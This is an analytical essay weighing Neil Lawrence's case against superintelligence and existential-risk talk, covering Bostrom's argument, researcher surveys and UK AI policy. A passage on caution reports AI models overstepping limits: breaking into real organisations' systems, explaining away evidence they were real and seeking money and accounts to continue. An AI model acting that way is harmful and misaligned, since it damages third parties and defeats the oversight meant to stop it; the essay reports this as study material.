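# Neil Lawrence's critique of superintelligence and existential risk from AI

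## Neil Lawrence and the argument he disputes

Neil Lawrence is a British computer scientist and the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge. He wrote *The Atomic Human* (2024), a book about the part of being human that machines cannot take over. Since 2016 he has argued that superintelligence, a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain, is a confused idea. He also objects to the way people talk about AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. He thinks such talk distracts from existing harms and from the power of large technology companies. He is enthusiastic about the technology itself and has spent most of his career trying to get it used.

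### Career and interests

Lawrence says in *Skin in the game*, an interview for the software investor Hg's podcast, that he trained as a mechanical engineer, read about neural networks while working on an oil rig, and went back to university for a PhD in machine learning. After a year at Microsoft Research he returned to academic work and became a professor at Sheffield, where he worked on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. He has also applied machine learning to film animation, Formula 1 strategy and medical research, according to BBC World Service's *The Life Scientific* (2025).

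He then spent three years as director of machine learning at Amazon. He told Hg that part of his work there was teaching teams to keep watching a machine-learning component after release, since one that helps today may be doing damage in six months. Cambridge made him its first DeepMind Professor in 2019. He has also served on the UK AI Council, a panel of outside experts that advised the government, and in 2023 was interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's advisory body on data and AI. He dates his worries about deployment to an earlier encounter with government over a plan to collect patients' records from family doctors. Officials handled the plan so badly that he concluded nobody in charge had thought deeply about it.

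Lawrence criticises the companies that dominate AI, but he also has close ties to industry. DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google owns, funded his chair with a gift to the university. Next Frontier AI's *Neil Lawrence, DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, University of Cambridge* (2026), an interview with him as a jury member for that European programme, describes him as academic lead of ai@cam, Cambridge's university-wide AI mission, and as co-founder and chief scientist of the company Trent AI, which gives him a commercial stake in AI.

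These interests do not all favour the same view of AI. DeepMind says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, and a sponsor with that aim is unlikely to welcome Lawrence calling the concept nonsense. But anyone with an AI company has some reason to prefer that customers and regulators see AI as a tool and not as a threat to the species. Lawrence makes a similar charge against technology chief executives, who he thinks talk up superintelligence to protect businesses that are "ripe for disruption".

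### Bostrom's argument

The case Lawrence disputes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Thorn, in *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, goes through the book chapter by chapter. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Machines will pass human ability. Bostrom thinks human-level AI is inevitable unless a global catastrophe intervenes, though he is careful about dates: forecasters in the 1940s put it twenty years away, and it has receded by about a year per year since. Once a computer can run a human-level intellect, faster hardware alone would carry it past any person.
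2. Improvement from there may be fast. Bostrom's term is the "speed of takeoff", meaning how quickly human-level AI leads to a system able to develop and deploy technologies that threaten humanity. A slow takeoff leaves people time to shape the system's goals or stop the process. A fast one could give a single system a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of a technological and material lead to dominate the world.
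3. Goals are independent of intelligence. This is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine need not be wise or kind.
4. Most goals favour the same means. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same things along the way, such as resources and self-preservation, because those help with nearly everything.
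5. People could therefore lose control for good. A machine with the job of making paperclips or calculating pi might take over every available resource, human bodies included, without any malice.

Bostrom considers ways to prevent that last outcome, such as sealing the machine off from the world ("boxing") or installing tripwires that shut it down at signs of dangerous behaviour. He thinks these barriers may fail, so the machine would also need goals that take proper account of human interests. But philosophers have no agreed way to measure those interests, let alone program them into a machine.

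Much of this argument claims less than its reputation suggests. The orthogonality thesis is that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible, not that engineers will build one. Instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to gather resources, but whether it acts on that reason depends on how it makes decisions and what other goals it has. Thorn notes that Bostrom himself stresses how hard it is to put probabilities on any of these scenarios, and still concludes that the stakes are high enough to take the warning seriously. A researcher can also accept some steps of the argument and reject others, for example by expecting machines to outperform people at everything but thinking extinction very unlikely. Lawrence rejects the first step, because he denies that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could simply have more of.

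He first made that objection in a 2016 review of Bostrom's book. *Living Together: Mind and Machine Intelligence*, a paper from May 2017, gave it a technical basis in what he calls the embodiment factor, the ratio of how much an entity can compute to how much it can communicate. In a letter in June 2023, weeks after prominent AI scientists and executives signed a public statement on extinction risk, he addressed what such warnings draw attention away from. *The Atomic Human* followed in 2024, about ten years after he started worrying about these issues. In 2026 he gave evidence to Parliament, and that September he discussed the same issues again on a podcast.

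### Do his colleagues agree with him?

One of Lawrence's claims is about other researchers, and it can be checked. Hg's interviewer put it to him that his doubts about a singular superintelligence were provocative. Lawrence answered that the provocative view was the opposite one, that "very few of my colleagues believe in that view", and that within the research community "pretty much no one thinks that". The few who do are vocal, he said, and journalists quote them often. (Earlier in the same conversation he had been milder, and put the talk that disturbed him down to "a minority of my colleagues".)

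Taken literally, "that view" is the belief that one can replicate a human being in a computer, which the big surveys of the field don't cover. But Lawrence was answering a question about superintelligence, so the surveys are still relevant to what he said. They need careful reading, because researchers respond very differently to the claim that machines will outperform people and the claim that this may cause extinction.

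Lawrence is wrong about his colleagues' views on whether machines will outperform people. In an early poll by Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. Bostrom's involvement might make a reader suspicious of that poll, but a much larger survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, got a similar answer. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, some 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point where "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The pooled forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, if science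 carried on without major disruption. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

Grace and colleagues also asked about superintelligence, which goes further than beating human workers at every task. If high-level machine intelligence existed, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. Grace and colleagues also described the argument that if AI did nearly all research, including research on AI, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right. These answers are hard to reconcile with "pretty much no one".

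The dates are uncertain and depend on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the 50% date jumped to 2116, although a machine that can do all the tasks ought to be able to do the jobs. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cite a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That supports Lawrence against people who say bigger models will be enough, but it doesn't support the claim that his colleagues reject the idea that AI will reach AGI. In a survey that O'Donovan's team at University College London ran in the summer of 2024, 51% of respondents agreed that AI research will *inevitably* lead to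 AGI, while 24% disagreed, according to Tech Brew (2025).

Extinction is where he has more of a point. Grace and colleagues put one of three questions to each respondent, all about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
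| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. The survey also covered eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance, and this is the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. More than half of those asked took a view similar to Lawrence's, saying that people's concerns about future AI risk came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

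The median of 5% deserves less weight than it got in the headlines. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction, so it should have the lower probability, but the table shows it with the higher one. Different people answered the two questions, but this reversal suggests that many were reacting to the wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who first saw example odds of other rare events gave far lower numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them assume an "AI-doomer" point of view.

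Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has a decent reply to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, she points out that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), did find the least concern among experts who knew least about AI safety, so the matter isn't settled. Grace's reply addresses the charge of a skewed sample but not the problem with the wording.

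Instead of asking for probabilities, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 free-text answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the full table, in which existential risk got 3.4%, alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values and under human control) 4.0%, advanced AI 2.0% and human disempowerment 1.0%. Together these account for at most about a tenth of researchers, and fewer if some answers fell under two headings. One weakness of the survey is its low response rate. The team reports 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey, and the 4,260 responses it analysed are about 4% of the people it emailed.

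The 3% and the 5% are compatible, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is happening now. Lawrence could therefore defensibly say that few of his colleagues have extinction as their main worry, but his actual claim was much broader.

All of these answers date from 2024 or before, and opinion has probably moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that the latest survey found more than half of the AI researchers questioned in favour of slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, about 35% chose slower and 38% chose faster. The questions differ, and a researcher might want a slowdown because of jobs or concentrated power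 rather than extinction, but it is no longer easy to describe unease about the most advanced systems as confined to a vocal few.

Lawrence's impression may partly reflect where he works. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at companies.

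## His case against superintelligence, and the replies

Lawrence began his 2016 review of *Superintelligence* by complaining that Bostrom never defines intelligence. He defined it himself as using information to take decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. He added the reference to a task after two readers, Rob Bensinger and Michael Tetelman, told him the original wording was sloppy. Without a task, the definition would favour an agent that did nothing, since doing nothing saves the most energy. The revised definition allows two agents to be compared, but only at a given task. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, gives the example of fetching a ball from over a fence. The direct route is the intelligent one, unless the neighbour is angry, in which case a roundabout route with some cover may be better.

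### Is intelligence one scale?

He later put this more vividly, telling John Koetsier in the TechFirst podcast episode *AGI* that an artificial general intelligence makes as much sense as an artificial general vehicle. A bicycle, a pickup truck and a spy plane are all good vehicles, and the best one depends on whether you want to keep fit, carry a load or outrun a missile. No design combines all their strengths, because the strengths conflict. Carrying capacity, for example, adds weight, which reduces speed. Lawrence thinks minds face similar trade-offs. Some people plan well and others improvise well. Who does better depends on how much uncertainty the task turns out to involve, and neither knows that in advance.

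He also dislikes where the idea came from. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the term "general intelligence" in support of Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, who thought of intelligence as something like height. That history is a good reason to be wary of ranking people, but it can't settle what machines will be able to do.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had already accused Bostrom, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), of treating intelligence as a quantity with a single value. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a harmless simplification, but he thought Bostrom's argument relied heavily on it, especially in claiming that machines would progress quickly from human ability to something far greater.

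Bensinger answered Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He points out that Bostrom calls the single scale inessential, and he restates the case without it, using a version by the philosopher David Chalmers. In that version, if people build a system that programs better than they do, that system can build one that programs better still, and so on. If skill at programming goes along with skill at other kinds of reasoning, those skills will rise sharply too.

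So the argument doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, but the new version rests on two separate assumptions, that each improvement makes the next one easier and that gains in programming carry over to other abilities. MIRI treats both as open questions. Because they are unsettled, the variety of intelligence is a decent argument against a *sudden* takeoff.

This argument is much weaker against machines outperforming people. Lawrence reads Bostrom as requiring a superintelligence to outperform people at every intelligent capability, but Bostrom's definition requires this only in "virtually all" domains, and his scenario needs even fewer. The abilities that would give a machine power over people are strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. A system could outperform people at all five and still be very bad at comforting the bereaved.

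Another important weakness of the comparison with vehicles is that a vehicle has to fit all its abilities into one body, while software doesn't. A company can run a planner and an improviser side by side, copy whichever is doing better and send each job to the system that suits it. Plenty of firms already make up for the lack of a general vehicle by owning a fleet. When Koetsier raised the idea of combining many superhuman components under some general management, Lawrence compared it to Chitty Chitty Bang Bang, the flying car of the children's story. That is a fair criticism of people who assume the parts will fit together easily, but a company can use many systems without joining them into one.

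### The embodiment factor

Lawrence's claim that human and machine intelligence differ in kind rests on the embodiment factor, which is computing power divided by communication bandwidth. He puts human speech or reading at about 60 bits a second, where a bit is the information in one fair coin toss, and rounds this up to 100. For the brain's computing power, he borrows an estimate that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. The last two rows below repeat the calculation for Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, using its approximate specifications.

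| | Operations per second | Bits per second | Embodiment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, 2017 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 10 |
| Human | 10¹⁸ | 10² | 10¹⁶ |
| B200, sending to neighbouring chips | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹² | about 300 |
| B200, sending over a data-centre network | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹¹ | about 5,000 |

Lawrence compares a person to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle wheels, with enormous power but hardly any way to get it onto the road, and a computer to a go-kart, with a small engine and suitable tyres. Because people can say so little of what they think, they put a lot of thought into choosing what to say and guessing what others mean. He illustrates this with a scene that the screenwriter Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home to find his partner, whose mother has been seriously ill, sitting silently on the sofa. He goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot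 drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she knows he has understood.

In the 2016 review, Lawrence uses this to argue against superintelligence. If our emotional intelligence grew out of our narrow channel, a machine might need a narrow channel too, and would then lose the benefits of a wide one. No machine could then beat us in every respect, because getting better at one thing would mean getting worse at another.

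Even when the comparison uses a modern chip, a person's embodiment factor is still more than a trillion times higher than a machine's. The gap would remain even with much larger errors, which matters because the human figure is very rough. A year earlier, Lawrence had assumed a thousandth of the computing power for a person and got a factor of 10¹³.

But a ratio doesn't show how large either quantity is. A device that did ten operations and sent one bit per second would score the same as the desktop. An engineer could also raise a chip's embodiment factor by giving it a slower cable, and nobody would think the chip had become more like a person. Predicting whether machines will outperform people requires looking at computing power and communication speed separately, and machines have gained on both. In 2017, by Lawrence's reckoning, 10¹⁸ operations a second was about the combined power of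 the fifty fastest supercomputers. About 500 B200 chips now reach it, at the lower numerical precision that AI uses, and the largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. If the estimate for the brain is anywhere near right, machines now exceed people in computing power as well as communication speed.

A machine also doesn't have to get its results the way people do, as Lawrence accepts in the same paper. He writes that machines are already overtaking us at many tasks because they communicate fast, and that with enough data an algorithm can predict people without the inner model of other minds that a friend relies on. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a study in which software judged people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly more accurately than their friends did. Judging personality takes much less understanding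 than knowing when to put the kettle on, and a machine may never share the experience that gives that gesture its meaning, but it would only need to predict people to manipulate them.

### Limits to prediction

Choosing an action intelligently requires predicting its consequences, and Lawrence argues that prediction eventually fails. He starts from Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of everything, and so can predict the whole future. A real intelligence always has a simplified model of the world and lacks most of the data. Even with a perfect model and complete data, exact calculation can take exponentially many steps.

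Errors then grow with time. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches sixteen times its starting size. The forecast is good for eight days. Halving the starting error, with better instruments or a finer model, extends that to ten days, but extending it to eighteen requires making the original starting error 32 times smaller. This is why Lawrence says that more computing power stops helping past a certain horizon.

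He compares the result to machining. Long ago, people built tools more precise than any hand and used them to make other tools, but physical limits kept the improvement from continuing forever. He expects intelligence to level off in the same way.

How much this matters depends on where it levels off, and here Lawrence concedes most of the argument. Bostrom thinks the limit is far above human level, and Lawrence says he tends to agree. He only doubts that the results would be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggests. He points out that machines were already far better than people at predicting the weather, and he didn't find that unimaginable.

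Sotala, who names Lawrence as a proponent of the argument, replies that the existence of a limit to prediction doesn't mean people are near it. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on limited energy, and it would be odd if the gains from intelligence ran out at exactly the size those constraints allow. His best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. The top participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted them 100 days ahead. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on it, so they probably weren't weighing vastly more factors, and predicting three times as far ahead didn't seem to take exponentially more effort.

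The tournaments also support Lawrence's case. Sotala notes that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away. Superforecasters are also human, so their success is only weak evidence of what a machine could do.

Lawrence's example of the weather offers a more direct test. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day hurricane forecasts about as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season so far. The model's forecasts of storms' paths were better, by up to 30% at five days, and its forecasts of their strength were about as good. An extra day is the sort of modest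 gain one would expect from Lawrence's argument, but it also means that forecasters with supercomputers and decades of practice hadn't reached the limit of what can be forecast.

In mathematics, where no noise accumulates, the obstacle is the number of possible steps. Lawrence thought that this, too, would slow machines down. He noted that computers took about twenty years to get from beating people at chess to beating them at Go, largely because Go offers around ten times as many moves at each turn. Sotala suggested that a system might learn which steps are worth taking, as mathematicians do, and so become superhuman at mathematics.

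This started to happen in 2026. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The following month, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

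Another of that month's results, described in Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), concerns a limit on how fast matrices can be multiplied. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the school method takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. According to OpenAI, its AI found a method with an exponent of 2.25 and then proved that no method can do better. If so, there is a limit, as Lawrence would expect, but human mathematicians hadn't reached it.

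None of this lets a machine foresee wars or elections, but Bostrom's scenario only requires it to have an advantage over people, who can't foresee them either. Sotala cites poker and warfare as activities where the outcome is uncertain but better moves still win more often.

Lawrence also uses unpredictability as an argument against Bostrom's own forecasts. Jules Verne foresaw in 1865 that Americans would be first to reach the Moon, but he had them fired there from a big gun. Regulators who prepare decades ahead for one particular danger from AI may make the same mistake. That is a good reason to distrust detailed scenarios. Lawrence goes further and calls Bostrom's concerns implausible because nobody can predict that far ahead. This doesn't follow, since someone who can't see thirty years ahead can't know that things will turn out fine either. Verne's example also shows that a forecast can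 be right about the outcome even when it is wrong about the method.

### Crude goals and caution

Bostrom argues that his paperclip machine wouldn't stop even if its target were a million paperclips, because a careful reasoner never puts the chance of having miscounted at exactly zero. The machine would keep using up resources to make sure it had made enough. Lawrence calls such a machine, brilliant and stupid at once, a "savant idiot", and thinks it contradicts the idea of superintelligence.

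Lawrence objects partly to the idea of a superintelligence with a single goal. He says that even the simplest human balances many aims that sometimes conflict, and adjusts them as the world changes. He argues that a machine with one crude goal would be worse at this than we are, so it would fail Bostrom's own test for superintelligence. Lawrence, who has built machine learning systems, adds that the objectives engineers write down suit narrow tasks like classification and don't amount to a final goal for a mind.

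Lawrence also thinks an intelligent machine would be more cautious. The Greek sceptic Aenesidemus recommended *epoché*, suspending judgement when in doubt, and Lawrence finds the same advice in the mathematics of control under uncertainty. When a mistake would be serious and more data is still coming in, it is better to wait, and to act only when the deadline leaves no more time to learn. On this view, a machine unsure how many paperclips it has should hold back rather than destroy the planet.

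Waiting is indeed the mathematically better choice, but only for an agent that counts the drawbacks of acting. Suppose one more round of checking raises the machine's chance of success by a small amount *p*, and success is worth *V* to it. Checking is worthwhile as long as *p* × *V* outweighs the drawbacks. For a person, these include the money and time spent and the harm to neighbours. If the machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it has no other use for the resources, the drawbacks count for zero and it never has a reason to stop. Greater intelligence would help it do this calculation correctly, but wouldn't change what it counts as a drawback.

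Lawrence's definition of intelligence also causes him trouble here. Since the correction, it has measured how economically an agent pursues a *given* task, whatever it is. A machine that made paperclips with hardly any waste would count as very intelligent at making paperclips. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals. Even if Lawrence reserves the word "superintelligence" for minds with rich and balanced goals, people would still have to deal with a machine that lacked such goals and planned better than we do.

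Davis argued that a machine would need to understand human morality to manipulate people, and he couldn't see why it would then be hard to make the machine follow that morality. He suggested telling it to do nothing that a list of admirable dead people would mostly have seriously disapproved of. MIRI replies that a machine could understand a motive without sharing it, just as a person can work out what a stranger wants without wanting it too. Developers would still have to get the machine to care about the list, and they couldn't rely on its own claim that it did.

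So far Lawrence is right that working systems don't behave like the paperclip machine. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, as Davis retells it, a machine takes over the galaxy's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without any such takeover. This is weak evidence, since no current system is capable of one, but it suggests that a machine can be given a single hard problem without pursuing it at the expense of everything else.

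His claim about caution has held up less well. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In July the company had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a closer look it changed its mind and identified two faults in the models themselves. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

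The most worrying case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could evidently read the evidence, but explained it away during the task. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was conclusive, which is close to the opposite of *epoché*. During the task it had also looked for money and accounts that would help it reach the next step, a small example of instrumental convergence.

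Another model, roughly as capable, did stop as soon as it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic reran parts of that incident, the model kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

These models were instructed to attack a target, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide anything. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Lawrence could also reply that a system this reckless isn't very intelligent. That may be true by his definition, but it didn't make the organisations the system broke into any safer.

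In follow-up tests that simulated the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks the improvement came from training changes such as adding more alignment exercises, which it found reduced the biased reasoning. Someone on Lawrence's side might take more comfort from these results, since they could also mean that caution grows with ability.

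## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Lawrence also objects to talk of existential risk on political grounds, because he thinks it draws attention away from present harms. This could be true even if the danger were real. He made this argument to the British government in June 2023, while ministers were deciding what to do about AI.

### The letter and the summit

On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats. Six days later all three signed a one-sentence public statement, along with hundreds of scientists and other prominent people. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

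On 6 June Lawrence (2023) wrote to Chloe Smith, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology. He didn't mention the statement or anyone who had signed it. He said he was concerned about the direction of the public debate, warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats", and asked ministers to get on with "pragmatic solutions" that people had already proposed. He named four:

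- the Online Safety Bill, which would make internet platforms deal with illegal content and protect children
- the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which would give the competition regulator new powers over the largest technology companies
- data intermediaries, organisations that manage data on behalf of the people it describes
- the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies disclose how they use algorithms

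He also backed the government's AI White Paper of March 2023. Under that plan, existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields while central government watched for new problems.

Lawrence signed the letter as interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and as a member of the AI Council, but he soon lost both roles. Minutes of the AI Council (2023) show that he and Smith attended its meeting on 21 June. That month the Tony Blair Institute recommended dissolving the council and having a new Foundation Model Taskforce report directly to the prime minister. By the autumn the government had more or less done this. Wendy Hall, another council member, told the UK Parliament in evidence that ministers had disbanded the council by the end of June and "quietly let go" the centre's board in August.

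In September Lawrence appeared before a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, alongside Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records Hogarth saying that he had found only one machine-learning researcher in Smith's old department. Lawrence replied that such talk left him "a little annoyed", since he worked at the frontier himself and had been advising government for seven years. He was also "utterly confused" that existing programmes got so little notice. The government was announcing a £30 million research hub for responsible AI at the same time as an AI safety summit, and the media had hardly mentioned the hub. He attributed this to the department being new and still getting established.

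The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Chan and Lawless (2023) reported for the Associated Press that 28 nations, including the United States and China, agreed to work together on potentially "catastrophic" risks from AI. Several leading companies also voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

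Extinction dominated some of the discussions "but by no means all", according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Press coverage was less balanced. Someone who attended wrote in a Royal Society (2023) blog that much of it emphasised risks that "may, or may not, emerge". Brent Mittelstadt, who works on data ethics at Oxford, complained in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024) that the choice of topics meant ignoring a large body of research on AI ethics and regulation. He asked why the government was so reluctant to regulate when the present risks were known and researchers had ways to address them.

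The subject came up again in September 2026, when Lawrence was the guest on *Should we worry about AI in health care?*, a podcast episode from the Health Foundation, a British health charity. The episode followed what its producers described as "a slew of doomsday headlines". Lawrence has also complained that talk of an AI race is a distraction.

Talk of extinction could make the public worry less about present harms, keep ministers from passing laws against them, or take money and staff from the people working on them. The evidence differs for each effect, so whether Lawrence was right in 2023 depends on which one is in question.

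### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best test of the effect on the public. In three online experiments in 2024, the researchers showed people five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

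The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of *immediate* harms. The last column is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

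| Rating of immediate harms | Study and participants | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 (3,000, US) | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 (4,800, US) | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 (4,800, US) | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 (3,000, half UK, half US) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 (4,800, US) | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
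| Significance | 2 (3,000, half UK, half US) | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Significance | 3 (4,800, US) | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, these numbers should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. The only clear effect is an increase, and Hoes and Gilardi later decided that the question used to measure it mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

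The exception is the 0.42 fall in how significant people thought immediate harms would be. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and was larger than any of the rises on the same scale. The bigger third study didn't reproduce it, but that study recruited only Americans, while half the people in the second were British, so it can't rule out an effect on the public Lawrence was concerned about.

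In all the groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, so a few frightening headlines seem unlikely to make them forget about bias or job losses. The experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage, and they can't show what happens to ministers. Someone filling in a survey can rate every danger nine out of ten, but ministers have limited time, and a week spent preparing for a summit can't be spent on something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer about funding, expertise or the attention of regulators.

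Extinction may also be a poor subject for anyone who wants the public to demand action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A theme that moves so few people is unlikely to be crowding out the others. But campaigners who use their airtime to talk about extinction may be giving up public pressure they could have gained by talking about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments weren't designed to measure that loss.

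### The laws Lawrence wanted

If extinction talk kept ministers from dealing with present harms, the measures in Lawrence's letter should have suffered. They mostly didn't.

| Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Online Safety Bill | Became law on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill | Became law in May 2024. The regulator first used its main new power in October 2025, on Google's search business |
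| Data intermediaries | No law of their own. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows schemes in which customers have a company pass their data to an authorised third party |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Voluntary in 2023. Ministers made it compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but departments were slow to publish |
| AI White Paper | The government kept the approach in February 2024 and gave regulators £10 million to build up their expertise |

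Legislation did more to address present harms than catastrophic risks. Concern about catastrophe led to a summit, an institute and some voluntary promises. Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

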